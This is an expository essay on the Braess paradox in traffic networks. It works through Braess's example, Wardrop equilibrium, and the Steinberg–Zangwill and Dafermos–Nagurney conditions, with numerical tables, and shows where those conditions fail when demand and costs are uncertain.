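# Conditions for the Braess paradox in traffic networks, and their limits when costs and demands are unknown

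## Braess's example and the direct way to test a road

The Braess paradox is that adding a road to a congested network can increase every driver's travel time, even though nobody has to use the new road and the number of drivers stays the same. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the example that gave the paradox its name. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is an English translation of his paper. According to *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"* (Nagurney and Boyce, 2005), a seminar in Münster prompted the work when Braess was 29 and did not know the existing research on traffic equilibrium.

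Several cities have reported what looks like the same effect in reverse, and Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) describe some of these cases in *The Braess Paradox*. Stuttgart added a street to relieve its centre, but congestion got worse, and traffic improved once the authorities closed the street again. New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and the expected jam did not happen. These cases are only suggestive, because a city cannot hold the number of trips constant while it closes a street.

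In a mathematical model the number of trips does stay constant, and the paradox can be worked out by arithmetic. Between 1983 and 2001, four pairs of researchers (Steinberg and Zangwill, Dafermos and Nagurney, Pas and Principio, Hagstrom and Abrams) worked out conditions for when it happens. It is harder to determine how useful those conditions are to a planner who knows the traffic and the roads only roughly. Braess's own network is the starting point for that question.

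### The network

A link is a one-way stretch of road between two junctions, and a route is a chain of links from an origin to a destination. An origin and a destination that people travel between form an origin-destination (O/D) pair, and the amount of traffic between them is the pair's demand, Q. Braess's network has only one O/D pair, but a real city has many, and the table of all their demands is the city's traffic matrix.

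Every link also has a cost function, which gives the link's travel cost (usually time) based on the traffic on it. The simplest useful kind is an affine cost, a fixed cost plus a slope times the flow. A link with cost 50 + x takes 50 minutes when empty and one minute more for each unit of flow. Planners mostly use a curved function, in which delay typically grows with the fourth power of flow (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025, *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*). Affine costs are cruder, but we can solve the example by hand with them.

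All traffic in the example runs from junction a to junction d, through b or c or both.

| Link | From, to | Cost at flow x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a to b | 10x |
| 2 | b to d | 50 + x |
| 3 (the new road) | b to c | 10 + x |
| 4 | a to c | 50 + x |
| 5 | c to d | 10x |

The new road is link 3 here and link 5 in the 1968 paper, because Braess numbered the links differently. Before it opens, drivers can take route P1, over links 1 and 2, or route P2, over links 4 and 5. Each route combines a short link that clogs quickly with a long one that hardly clogs. The new road creates a third route, P3, over links 1, 3 and 5, which uses both short links and avoids both long ones.

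### Where the traffic settles

Predicting the flows requires a rule for how drivers choose routes. In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), Wardrop wanted a way to judge a future road improvement. Assigning every vehicle to the quickest route was difficult because speeds depend on flows, so moving the traffic changes which route is quickest. Wardrop instead looked for a pattern, now called user equilibrium, in which no driver can shorten the journey by changing route. All used routes of an O/D pair then have the same cost, called the pair's equilibrium cost, and no unused route costs less.

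Boyles and colleagues derive this by assuming that each driver wants the fastest route and knows the travel times. They consider both assumptions reasonable for rush-hour commuters but poor for tourists near a national park. In the model, traffic is also steady over the period and infinitely divisible, like a fluid.

With a demand of 6 and no new road, a flow of h₁ on P1 gives that route a cost of 10h₁ + (50 + h₁) = 50 + 11h₁. Likewise, P2 costs 50 + 11h₂. The two costs are equal only if the traffic splits evenly, in which case each route carries 3 and costs 83.

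Open the new road and leave everyone where they are. P3 is empty, and a driver who tried it would pay 30 on link 1, 10 on link 3 and 30 on link 5, which makes 70. So the old pattern is no longer an equilibrium. Boyles and colleagues follow what happens next one driver at a time, treating the demand of 6 as six vehicles:

| Stage | Flow on P1, P2, P3 | Cost of P1, P2, P3 | Total cost over all drivers |
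|---|---|---|---|
| The new road opens | 3, 3, 0 | 83, 83, 70 | 498 |
| One driver leaves P2 for P3 | 3, 2, 1 | 93, 82, 81 | 524 |
| One driver leaves P1 for P3 | 2, 2, 2 | 92, 92, 92 | 552 |

The first driver to move saves 2 minutes but adds 10 minutes to the trip of each of the three drivers on P1, because link 1 now carries four vehicles. Their trips now take 93 minutes, and one of them switches to the first driver's route, which takes 81. The switch raises the time on that route to 92 minutes, so the second driver saves 1 minute instead of the expected 12. After that, no driver can save time by switching, and all six trips take 9 minutes longer than before the road opened.

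The same answer comes out of the equations without any story about who moves first. Nagurney and Nagurney write each route's cost in terms of the route flows:

- P1 costs 50 + 11h₁ + 10h₃
- P2 costs 50 + 11h₂ + 10h₃
- P3 costs 10 + 10h₁ + 10h₂ + 21h₃

Suppose all three routes carry traffic. Equal costs on P1 and P2 force h₁ = h₂. Equal costs on P1 and P3 then give 9h₁ + 11h₃ = 40, and since the flows add up to 6, h₃ = 6 − 2h₁. The solution is h₁ = h₂ = h₃ = 2, and each route has a cost of 92.

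The assumption about which routes carry traffic needs checking, because a wrong guess can also produce plausible numbers. If drivers used only P1 and P2, each of those routes would cost 83, while P3 would cost 70. If everyone took P3, it would cost 136, while P1 would cost only 110. Both guesses fail the definition because an unused route costs less than a used one. Putting 2 on each route satisfies it. Guessing the used routes is easy in a network this small, but having to know them in advance causes much of the trouble with the conditions in later sections.

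### Why nobody goes back

If all six drivers ignored the new road, each trip would take 83 minutes again, but each driver who leaves it makes their own trip longer. If one driver on P3 returns to P1, link 1 still carries four vehicles and takes 40 minutes, while link 2 now carries three and takes 53. The driver's trip takes 93 minutes, one more than before. The one driver left on P3 would then have a trip of 81 minutes, and going back to P2 would lengthen it to 83.

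The paradox also occurs when traffic is modeled as separate cars instead of a fluid. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) does this with six cars and finds the same costs when each driver settles on one route, 83 without the new road and 92 with it. If the drivers instead pick routes at random, with probabilities such that no one can do better on average, the expected cost with the new road is about 93.7. The same calculation gives 88.5 for the old network, so the new road still raises the cost, but by about 5 instead of 9.

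Wardrop's second criterion, now usually called the system optimum, is the traffic pattern with the lowest average journey time. In this network at demand 6, the system optimum puts 3 on each old route and nothing on the new one, for a total journey time of 498, against 552 at equilibrium. A controller who assigned routes could always leave a useless road empty, so the paradox never occurs under system optimisation, as Nagurney and Nagurney stress.

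The two patterns differ because drivers do not bear the delay they cause to others. With 3 units of traffic on each old route, one more unit on link 1 delays three others by 10 minutes each, and one more on link 2 delays three others by one minute each. Taking P1 therefore imposes 33 minutes on other people. Taking P3 imposes 60, because it uses both links 1 and 5, where delays rise fastest with traffic. Nagurney and Nagurney give tolls equal to these delays, with 30 on links 1 and 5, 3 on links 2 and 4, and nothing on the new road. With tolls included, each old route costs 116 and P3 costs 130, so self-interested drivers do not use the new road.

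### What counts as the paradox

From here on, "the paradox" means that an O/D pair has a higher equilibrium cost with the new road than without it, at the same demand. Moreira and Zverovich (2026) make the same comparison for Braess's network in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, at a given total flow. The total flow matters because the paradox occurs in this network only for demands between about 2.58 and 8.89, as Pas and Principio showed.

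With several O/D pairs, a definition of the paradox must specify whose travel cost rises. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Braess paradox*, following Dafermos and Nagurney, considers whether a new route for one pair raises that pair's own cost, but the route can instead harm drivers of another pair. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) gives an example from a different traffic model, in which a road keeps its free-flow time until it is full. Some drivers go from 1 to 3, either directly in 60 minutes or through junction 2, where the first leg takes 15. Others go from 2 to 3, which takes 30 minutes on a clear road. Drivers from 1 crowd onto this shared leg until it takes 45 minutes and the detour is no faster than the direct road. If the link from 1 to 2 is closed, drivers starting at 2 save 15 minutes and those starting at 1 lose nothing. The example counts under the definition adopted here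 because the link raises the cost of travel from 2 to 3, even though it does not raise the cost for the pair that gained the route.

Hagstrom and Abrams use an even broader definition, comparing the equilibrium with all other possible flows. Any definition that compares equilibrium costs assumes that traffic settles into an equilibrium. *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (2026) acknowledges that real traffic varies over time and may never reach one.

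### The minimisation problem behind the equilibrium

Guessing which routes are used is impractical in a city. Another method works when costs are separable, meaning that each link's cost depends only on its own flow. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten published it in 1956, and Braess later found it independently. The method takes the area under each link's cost function from zero up to the link's flow, and adds these areas over all links. The user equilibrium is the set of flows that minimizes this sum while carrying all the demand.

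To see why, move a small amount of traffic from one route to another. The sum changes by that amount times the difference between the two routes' costs. If any driver has a lower-cost route available, moving traffic to it reduces the sum, so at the minimum no driver has one. Boyles and colleagues compare the sum to potential energy, with traffic moving towards lower-cost routes as a ball rolls downhill, and equilibrium at the bottom of the valley. If costs never fall as flow rises, the problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

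For Braess's network, with f for the flow on each link, the sum is

5f₁² + 50f₂ + f₂²/2 + 10f₃ + f₃²/2 + 50f₄ + f₄²/2 + 5f₅².

The sum equals 399 when the road opens, 392 after one driver has switched and 386 at the new equilibrium. Over the same steps, the total cost rises from 498 to 552. The two can move in opposite directions because, with affine costs, the sum includes all of the fixed costs but only half of the congestion costs. Using the new road lowers the drivers' combined fixed costs by 80 and raises their congestion costs by 134. The sum therefore falls by 13 (80 less half of 134), while the total cost rises by 54.

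The minimisation also shows that the equilibrium cost is a single number, so the costs compared in the paradox are well defined. If every cost function is strictly increasing, only one pattern of link flows is an equilibrium, though different route flows may produce it in larger networks. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) note in *Wardrop Equilibria* that link costs are the same across all equilibria even when some cost functions are flat in places.

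The separability requirement limits where the method applies. Braess pointed out that the method relies on a symmetry between drivers, who must delay each other equally, so it fails when cars and trucks share a road.

### Two equilibria and a subtraction

An instance is a network together with exact cost functions and an exact traffic matrix. We can test whether adding a proposed road to an instance causes the paradox by solving the minimisation problem with and without the road and comparing the equilibrium costs for each O/D pair. This test requires no theory of the paradox.

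This works at the scale of a city. IMA's *Network Models of Route Choice* cites practical networks with more than a thousand zones, a million O/D pairs and a billion used routes. The standard Frank–Wolfe method doesn't require a list of routes beforehand. It computes the current link costs, finds the lowest-cost route for each pair, shifts part of the traffic towards those routes and repeats. Correa and Stier-Moses name more than a dozen software packages for equilibrium and related traffic models.

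The method gives an approximate answer, so both runs have to be accurate enough that the remaining error is small compared with the difference between them. Shortcuts can also give wrong results. Braess examined one that loads traffic in instalments, each onto whichever route is then quickest, and showed that at a demand of 20 it puts traffic on P3, which carries none at equilibrium. Choosing among many roads takes much more work because roads can interact, and twenty candidates form more than a million possible combinations.

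Still, for one road and one instance, the direct test gives the answer. A condition for the paradox is useful beyond that if it explains why the cost rises, saves computation when there are many roads to try, or needs less information than the whole instance. Comparing two numbers like 83 and 92 shows that the cost rises but doesn't explain why. Needing less information matters most in practice, because planners have to estimate the instance. Correa and Stier-Moses describe how planners calibrate cost functions from historical data and update old traffic matrices with traffic counts. For a road that does not exist yet, the demand and the new link's cost function are forecasts.

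## Steinberg and Zangwill's formula for adding one route

Steinberg and Zangwill (1983), in *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox*, gave a formula for the change in equilibrium cost when a new route opens in a network of any shape. Park (2009) writes in *Detecting Braess Paradox Based on Stable Dynamics in General Congested Transportation Networks* that earlier studies had covered only special or simple networks. Steinberg and Zangwill presented their condition for the paradox as necessary and sufficient "under reasonable assumptions", and concluded from it that the paradox is about as likely to occur as not.

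The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Every link must have an affine cost that depends only on its own flow. The equations for the new route flows must have exactly one solution. In *The Classical Braess Paradox Problem Revisited*, Hwang and Cho (2015) consider this uniqueness requirement the main restriction on the 1983 result. The same old routes must also carry traffic before and after the new route opens. In *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*, Verbree and Cherukuri (2023) treat the change in reverse, as removing a road, and call this last requirement a "limiting assumption".

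### From equal costs to a formula

In a network with one O/D pair, a new route has two effects on the costs of the old routes that carry traffic. Drivers on the new route add delay to every link it shares with an old route, and the drivers who left the old routes no longer cause delay on those routes.

Two tables of slopes measure these effects. The first, M, has one row and one column for each old route. Its entry for routes i and j is the total slope of the links they share, which is the delay that one more unit of traffic on j adds to i. Each diagonal entry is therefore a route's own total slope. The second, m, is a single column with the total slope of the links that each old route shares with the new one.

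Let h be the flow on the new route, δ the column of changes in the old routes' flows, and u the change in the equilibrium cost. The old routes all cost the same before the opening and all cost the same after it, so each of their costs changes by u. With e for a column of ones, this gives

Mδ + hm = ue.

Demand is fixed, so everyone on the new route came from an old one, and the changes in δ add up to −h. Writing e' for a row of ones, which adds up the entries of the column after it, we get

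e'δ = −h.

The first equation gives δ = uM⁻¹e − hM⁻¹m, where M⁻¹ is the inverse of M. Putting this into the second equation and solving for u gives

**u = h (e'M⁻¹m − 1) / (e'M⁻¹e).**

Each unit of traffic on the new route delays the old routes by the amounts in m. To cancel those delays exactly, e'M⁻¹m units of traffic would have to leave the old routes, but only one does, which leaves a shortfall of e'M⁻¹m − 1. Dividing by e'M⁻¹e converts the shortfall into minutes, because 1/(e'M⁻¹e) is the amount by which one extra unit of demand would raise the equilibrium cost of the old network. That amount is positive, so when h is positive, the cost rises and the paradox occurs exactly when e'M⁻¹m exceeds 1, and the cost falls when it is less than 1.

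If a new route shares no links with the old ones, every entry of m is zero, so adding the route lowers the cost. *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* proves that adding a road directly from the origin to the destination can't raise the cost, even if the cost functions are curved, as long as they never decrease.

### The formula on Braess's network

P1 and P2 share no links, and each has a total slope of 11, so M has 11 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The new route P3 shares link 1 with P1 and link 5 with P2, so m = (10, 10).

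One unit of traffic on P3 therefore adds 10 minutes to each old route. To cancel this increase, each old route would have to lose 10/11 of a unit, or 20/11 (about 1.82) in total. Only one unit moves to P3, so the old routes still have about 0.82 units too many. In the old network, each extra unit of demand adds 5.5 minutes to the cost, because it splits between two routes with a slope of 11 each. The excess therefore adds 4.5 minutes. P3 carries 2 units at equilibrium, so the cost rises by 9 minutes, from 83 to 92.

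For a network with four junctions and any affine costs, the calculation reduces to comparing two products. Zverovich and Avineri (2012), in *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network*, subtract the product of the slopes of links 2 and 4 from the product of the slopes of links 1 and 5, then divide by the sum of all four slopes. Here that gives (100 − 1)/22, which is again 4.5. While all three routes carry traffic, the new road does harm if the old links on its route have a larger product of slopes than the old links it bypasses.

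In larger networks with several O/D pairs, each pair has its own unknown cost change and its own demand equation, and Hwang and Cho write the solution as a ratio of two determinants multiplied by h. Milchtaich (2006), in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, calls formulas of this kind "rather complicated".

An electrical analogy makes the 4.5 easier to picture. *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* treats the slope of a link as a resistance. If we do the same with Braess's old network and send one unit of current from a to d, half of it goes each way, losing 5 volts on each link with a slope of 10 and 0.5 volts on each link with a slope of 1. If d is at 0 volts, then b is at 0.5 and c is at 5. The difference, 4.5, equals the cost increase per unit of traffic on the new road. A wire between b and c would carry current from c to b, but drivers go from b to c because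 that lets them avoid the two fixed costs of 50.

### How demand and fixed costs come back in

The demand of 6 and the fixed costs affect the result through h and through the list of old routes in M. The formula still seems to require much less information than the direct test, because neither the demand nor any fixed cost appears in M or m, and so the slopes alone seem to determine the sign.

Whether h is positive depends on whether anyone wants to use the new route. At demand 6, P3 takes 70 minutes when it opens and the old routes take 83, a gap of 13 minutes. Each unit of traffic that moves to P3 adds 11 minutes to P3 and 4.5 minutes to the old routes, so the gap shrinks by 6.5 minutes per unit and closes once 2 units have moved.

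Changing the new road's fixed cost changes the gap but not M or m. With a fixed cost of 30 instead of 10, P3 would cost 90 on opening day, so nobody would use it and the equilibrium would stay the same. With a fixed cost of 0, the gap would be 23 minutes, about 3.54 units would move to P3, and the equilibrium cost would rise by about 15.9 instead of 9. As long as the old routes stay in use, a faster new road raises the equilibrium cost more. In a similar example from Milchtaich, trips take 21 minutes, but only 20 if the connecting road is so slow that nobody takes it.

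The new road's slope also has no effect on the sign, although a steeper slope reduces h and therefore the size of the rise. Zverovich (2018), in *The Likelihood of Braess' Paradox in Traffic Networks*, shows that in networks with four junctions this slope does not affect whether the paradox occurs at some level of demand. The new road's fixed cost does affect this. Under Zverovich's condition, no demand would produce the paradox in Braess's network if that cost were 50 or more, although e'M⁻¹m would still be 20/11.

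The second effect is larger, because a change in the list of used routes can reverse the sign. Suppose link 4 had a fixed cost of 150 instead of 50, with the demand and all the slopes unchanged. Before the new road opens, all 6 units then take P1, at a cost of 116, because even an empty P2 costs 150. M now includes only P1, so it is the single number 11, and m is 10. The value of e'M⁻¹m drops from 20/11 to 10/11, so the cost falls. Solving for the equilibrium confirms this, with about 3.83 units moving to P3 and the cost dropping from 116 to about 112.2.

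The formula also rules out a rise whenever only one old route carries traffic. The slope that the new route shares with the old one can't exceed the old route's total slope, so e'M⁻¹m is at most 1. Zverovich and Avineri likewise find that the paradox can occur in the four-junction network only if both P1 and P2 carry traffic before the new road opens.

Demand can change the list in the same way. Verbree and Cherukuri give an example with three old routes, which we can call A, B and C, and a link with zero cost that creates a fourth. The new route shares a slope of 2 with A, 2 with B and nothing with C. At low demand nobody uses C, because of its high fixed cost. As demand grows, C starts to carry traffic. Applying the formula at two levels of demand gives opposite signs:

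| Demand | Old routes in use | e'M⁻¹m | Cost without and with the new link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B | 7/6 | 4.429, 4.500 |
| 10 | A, B, C | 20/21 | 14.421, 14.414 |

The differences are small, but both rows use the same cost functions. A planner who knew every slope exactly and was unsure only about demand couldn't say whether the new link would help.

### When drivers abandon the old routes

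The derivation sets the costs of the old routes equal both before and after the new route opens. If drivers abandon an old route, its cost can be higher than the others', and the first equation no longer holds.

In Braess's network this happens when demand is low. Here are the formula's results at four levels of demand, next to the correct ones. For each demand, h comes from dividing the opening-day gap by 6.5, as before:

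| Demand | Gap on opening day | h from the equations | Change from the formula | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 4.77 | +21.5 | −9 |
| 3 | 26.5 | 4.08 | +18.3 | +6.5 |
| 6 | 13 | 2 | +9 | +9 |
| 10 | −5 | −0.77 | −3.5 | 0 |

At demand 2, the equations assign 4.77 units of flow to the new route and about −1.38 to each old route. Flows cannot be negative, and in the actual equilibrium everyone takes P3, which then takes 52 minutes. Nobody gains by going back to P1 or P2, which would now take 70 minutes. Each driver's trip took 61 minutes before the road opened, so the road saves everyone 9 minutes, whereas the formula gives an increase of more than 21.

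At demand 3, everyone also moves to P3, but this time the cost does rise. The formula gets the direction right but the size badly wrong, so the false premise is harder to notice if someone checks only the sign. At demand 10, the new route has a higher cost than the old ones even before anyone uses it, so h should be zero. The old and new routes all carry traffic only when demand is between about 3.64 and 8.89.

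Hwang and Cho's paper contains a case of this kind. They replace the two costs of 10x in Braess's network with x, keep the demand at 6, and find that the new road cuts the equilibrium cost from 56 to 28. They present this as agreeing with their test, which is derived from the 1983 formula. But each old route now has a total slope of 2 and shares a slope of 1 with the new route, so e'M⁻¹m is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the formula gives no change. The cost halves because every driver switches to the new route, whereas their theorem assumes that every old route keeps some traffic.

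The assumption becomes less reasonable as the new route attracts more traffic, because the changes in the old flows are proportional to h. A minor road that attracts few drivers won't empty a busy route, but a major road that planners expect many drivers to use might.

With the full instance, one can check the assumption afterwards, because the equations give the new flow on every route as well as the change in cost. If no flow is negative and no unused route has a lower cost than the used ones, the flows are an equilibrium and the formula's answer is correct. The impossible flows at demand 2 would fail this check. But the check requires the demand and all the fixed costs, so anyone who can do it could also run the direct test.

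If the check fails, the calculation has to start again with a different set of used routes. Three routes allow seven possible sets, and ten allow 1,023. Zverovich and Avineri work out the equilibrium cost for each of the seven sets in the three-route case. They find that the paradox can occur under four combinations of routes used before and after the opening, one of which is the case with all routes in use. Each combination has its own condition.

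Steinberg later addressed abandoned routes directly in *The Prevalence of Paradoxes in Transportation Equilibrium Problems* (Steinberg and Stone, 1988), which shows that making one route more prone to congestion can cause drivers to abandon a different route while they continue to use the first. To test for this, the paper uses a linear complementarity problem, which requires each route either to carry no traffic or to have the lowest travel cost. The solution identifies which routes are used, although Hwang and Cho point out that the method still assumes unique route flows.

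In some networks, part of the formula's answer still holds when roads empty. *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* studies rectangular grids in which all the old roads have the same cost function and lead towards the destination. Every route across such a grid has the same number of links, so the fixed costs cancel out, and every road carries traffic before the new one opens, whatever the demand. The paper's formula for the congestion part of the minimisation problem is exact until the new road draws enough traffic to empty one of the old ones. After that it gives only a lower bound, which is enough to prove that the paradox requires a higher voltage at the end of the new road than at its start, as in Braess's network. In these grids, a calculation that assumes every road stays in use can therefore rule out the paradox, but it can't confirm it at a particular demand. Verbree and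 Cherukuri's example shows that this isn't true of all networks. With all three old routes in use, the formula gives a fall in cost, but at demand 2, when C is empty, the cost rises.

### One new link, several new routes

The formula applies to adding one route, but a planner adds a link, which can create several routes. In Braess's network, the new link from b to c creates only one, because there is only one way to reach b and one way to continue from c. If there were three ways to reach b and two ways to continue from c, the link could create six new routes.

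According to Hwang and Cho, the 1983 paper also covers the addition of several routes, again on the assumption that the equations have a unique solution. Each new route j has its own flow hⱼ and its own column mⱼ of slopes shared with the old routes. With a single O/D pair, the equations then give

u = Σ hⱼ (e'M⁻¹mⱼ − 1) / (e'M⁻¹e),

where the sum runs over the new routes. If e'M⁻¹mⱼ is above 1 for every new route that carries traffic, the cost rises, and if it is below 1 for all of them, the cost falls. If some are above and some below, the sign depends on how much traffic each new route carries, and so on demand and the fixed costs even when the list of old routes is known.

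The new routes can also belong to different O/D pairs. Hwang and Cho take Braess's network, which has 6 units of traffic from a to d, and add one unit from b to d and one from c to d. The new road gives drivers from a the route P3, and it gives drivers from b a route to d through c. Drivers from c get no new route because they start past the new road.

| Trip | Cost before | Cost after | Change per unit of flow on the new road |
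|---|---|---|---|
| a to d | 88.5 | 94.4 | +4.5 |
| b to d | 54.4 | 53.8 | −0.5 |
| c to d | 35.9 | 42.4 | +5 |

The new road carries about 1.31 units in total. Those units can be split between drivers from a and b in more than one way, but here the cost changes depend only on the total. The drivers from c, who gain no new route, lose the most because traffic from the new road joins them on link 5.

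## Dafermos and Nagurney's test for roads that affect each other

Steinberg and Zangwill's formula assumes that traffic on one link never delays traffic on another. This is often untrue where roads meet. A driver joining a motorway has to wait for a gap in the main traffic, and one turning across a road has to wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic. Boyles and colleagues add that on rural highways, oncoming traffic makes it harder to overtake a slow vehicle. Dafermos and Nagurney (1984), in *On some traffic equilibrium theory paradoxes*, worked out how a new route changes travel costs in networks where traffic on one link can delay traffic on another.

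### Costs that depend on other roads

When costs are affine, their slopes form a square matrix G. The entry in row a and column b is the travel time that one more unit of flow on link b adds to link a. Each link's own slope is on the diagonal, and if costs are separable, every other entry is zero. G is symmetric if any two links delay each other equally. It is usually asymmetric; for example, traffic on a main road delays traffic on a slip road much more than the reverse.

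Without symmetry, we can't find the equilibrium by minimising the area under the cost functions, because that area depends on the order in which we add the flows. Dafermos (1980), in *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, instead described the equilibrium as a flow pattern f* for which no reassignment of traffic would reduce the total cost if link costs stayed fixed at c(f*), their values at equilibrium. That is, c(f*)·(f − f*) ≥ 0 for every flow pattern f that carries the demand. Dafermos also gave an algorithm for finding f*, so we can still test a road by computing two equilibria. Patil (2023), in *A fresh look at symmetric traffic assignment and algorithm convergence*, shows that when the interactions are symmetric, several of the fastest algorithms for separable costs still work.

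Strong interactions can also produce several equilibria. In an example from Boyles and colleagues, six vehicles choose between two parallel roads with costs x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂. If they split evenly, both roads cost 9. But if all six take the same road, it costs 6 and the other would cost 12, so nobody switches. The equilibrium cost is either 6 or 9, so it's unclear which to compare with the cost after a new road opens.

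Dafermos and Nagurney avoid this by assuming that costs are strongly monotone. This means that, for any two flow patterns, the sum over all links of the change in cost times the change in flow is at least α times the sum of the squared flow changes, for some fixed positive α. For affine costs, the condition is that G is positive definite, so x'Gx is positive for every nonzero column x. Nagurney (2014), in *Traffic Network Equilibrium*, interprets the condition as requiring each link's cost to depend mainly on its own flow. The two parallel roads fail the condition because moving one vehicle from the first to the second makes the first 1 minute slower and the second 1 minute faster, which gives a sum of −2.

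### The matrix H

The equations for adding a route are the same as before, but M and m now include the delay that traffic on one link causes on another. The entry of M for old routes i and j is the total delay that one more unit of traffic on j adds to i, whether or not the two routes share a link.

With one O/D pair, the equations are again Mδ + hm = ue and e'δ = −h, where u is the change in the equilibrium cost. Substituting for h gives

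Hδ = ue, where H = M − me'.

We therefore subtract m from every column of M to get H. Entry (i, j) of H is the time saved on old route i when one unit of traffic moves from old route j to the new route. A negative entry means that route i gets slower.

Solving for u gives the determinant formula, which Hwang and Cho restate for any number of O/D pairs. For one pair it is

**u = h × det H / det K,**

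where K is M with a column of ones added on the right, a row of ones added below and a zero in the corner. If costs are separable, this is Steinberg and Zangwill's formula in another form. With several pairs, we subtract m only from the columns for routes of the pair that gains the new route, and the determinants include extra rows and columns that hold the demands fixed.

In Braess's network, M has 11 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and m is (10, 10). Writing matrices row by row,

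H = [1, −10; −10, 1].

These entries match what happened when the first driver left P2 for P3. P2 became 1 minute faster and P1 became 10 minutes slower. The determinant of H is 1 − 100 = −99, and that of K is −22. Their ratio is again 4.5 minutes per unit, or 9 minutes for the 2 units on the new road.

Now suppose that links 2 and 4 cross at a point where traffic on link 4 has priority. Each unit of flow on link 4 adds 0.5 to the cost of link 2, and traffic on link 2 has no effect on link 4. P1 uses link 2 and P2 uses link 4, so only one entry of M changes:

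| | Without the crossing | With the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| M | [11, 0; 0, 11] | [11, 0.5; 0, 11] |
| H | [1, −10; −10, 1] | [1, −9.5; −10, 1] |
| det H | −99 | −94 |
| det K | −22 | −21.5 |
| Rise per unit on the new road | 4.5 | 4.37 |
| Units on the new road | 2 | 2.08 |
| Cost before and after | 83, 92 | 83.77, 92.85 |

The rise per unit is smaller because a driver who leaves P2 for the new road also leaves the crossing, which saves everyone on P1 half a minute. The total rise is slightly larger, about 9.08 minutes, because the crossing makes the old routes slower to begin with, so more drivers switch to the new road.

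### When H rules out a rise

Dafermos and Nagurney also gave a test that doesn't require the new flow h. Multiplying Hδ = ue by the row δ' gives

δ'Hδ = u(e'δ) = −uh.

If H is positive semidefinite, meaning that x'Hx is never negative, then −uh can't be negative either. Since h is positive, u can't be positive, so the new route does not raise the cost for the O/D pair it joins. The same argument works with several pairs because the other pairs' demands don't change.

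Braess's network fails this test, since x = (1, 1) gives 1 − 10 − 10 + 1 = −18. But failing the test does not prove that the cost rises. When costs are separable and all three routes carry traffic, H = [s₂, −s₁; −s₅, s₄], where s₁, s₂, s₄ and s₅ are the slopes of links 1, 2, 4 and 5. As before, the cost rises exactly when s₂s₄ is less than s₁s₅, but H is positive semidefinite only when s₂s₄ is at least the square of the average of s₁ and s₅. The two thresholds are equal in Braess's network because s₁ and s₅ are both 10. If s₅ were 1, the cost would fall whenever s₂s₄ exceeded 10, but the test would rule out a rise only when s₂s₄ was at least 30.25.

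Hwang and Cho explain that for curved cost functions, G has to contain average slopes between the old and new equilibrium flows. We can't calculate those averages without knowing the new equilibrium, so the test loses most of its practical advantage.

One corollary extends the earlier result for a new route that shares no link with the old ones. If traffic on the new route doesn't delay the old routes in any other way, m is zero and H equals M. M is positive semidefinite because x'Mx equals f'Gf, where f is the vector of link flows that x produces. The new route therefore can't raise the cost for its own origin-destination pair. The same holds for nonlinear costs, because strong monotonicity makes the matrix of average slopes positive definite too.

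Nagurney's *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases* (2010) states the condition about other delays as the assumption that the old links' costs do not depend on flows on the new links. Suppose 6 units of traffic use a single road with cost 50 + x, so each trip takes 56 minutes. A separate road with cost 55 + x then opens. Its traffic has priority where the two roads cross, so each unit on the new road adds 1.5 minutes to trips on the old one. At the new equilibrium, 2 units use the new road, 4 stay on the old one, and both roads take 57 minutes. Every trip takes a minute longer than before, although the roads share no link and G is positive definite.

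Like the 1983 formula, the derivation assumes that all the old routes stay in use. A result about demand shows that the corollary holds without this assumption.

### What extra demand does to costs

In the same 1984 paper, Dafermos and Nagurney showed that extra demand for one O/D pair always raises that pair's own cost but can lower the cost for other pairs. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023), in *Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, credit Hall (1978) with the result about a pair's own cost and prove a version for separable costs. If we multiply each pair's change in cost by its change in demand and add up the products, the sum can't be negative, so when only one pair's demand changes, its cost can't move in the opposite direction. This inequality follows from the definition of equilibrium and the monotonicity of costs, so it holds whichever routes carry traffic.

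Boyles and colleagues calculate that an extra unit of demand adds 31/13 minutes, about 2.38, in Braess's network with the new road open and demand near 6. Without the new road, it adds 5.5 minutes. The harm from the new road therefore shrinks as demand grows beyond 6, an instance of Nagurney's 2010 result.

An example by Fisk (1979), which Cominetti and colleagues describe, shows how other pairs can benefit. Three roads run from a to b, from b to c and directly from a to c, with costs x, x and 90 + x. Only the demand from a to b changes:

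| Trip | Demand | Cost with 1 unit from a to b | Cost with 4 units from a to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to b | 1, then 4 | 4 | 6 |
| a to c | 20 | 107 | 108 |
| b to c | 100 | 103 | 102 |

The extra traffic slows the road from a to b, so one unit of the traffic from a to c switches to the direct road, which leaves more room on the road from b to c. The cost of a trip can fall even when all demands double. If the demands for the three trips start at 60, 30 and 6, doubling them lowers the cost of the trip between b and c from 24 to 18. Cominetti and colleagues also cite Fisk and Pallottino (1981), who showed that such effects could occur in Winnipeg.

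A completely separate road affects the old network in the same way as a fall in demand, because the drivers who take it no longer delay anyone on the old roads. The cost for the pair it serves therefore can't rise, even if some old routes empty, but the cost for other pairs can. For example, suppose 4 units travel from a to b in Fisk's network, and a separate lane opens with cost 1 + x that only they may use. Three units take it, and the cost from a to b falls from 6 to 4. The old road from a to b is now less congested, so more of the traffic from a to c goes through b, and the cost from b to c rises from 102 to 103. Under the definition adopted earlier, this is the Braess paradox, although the lane shares no link with any old route.

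### Many routes, and several new ones

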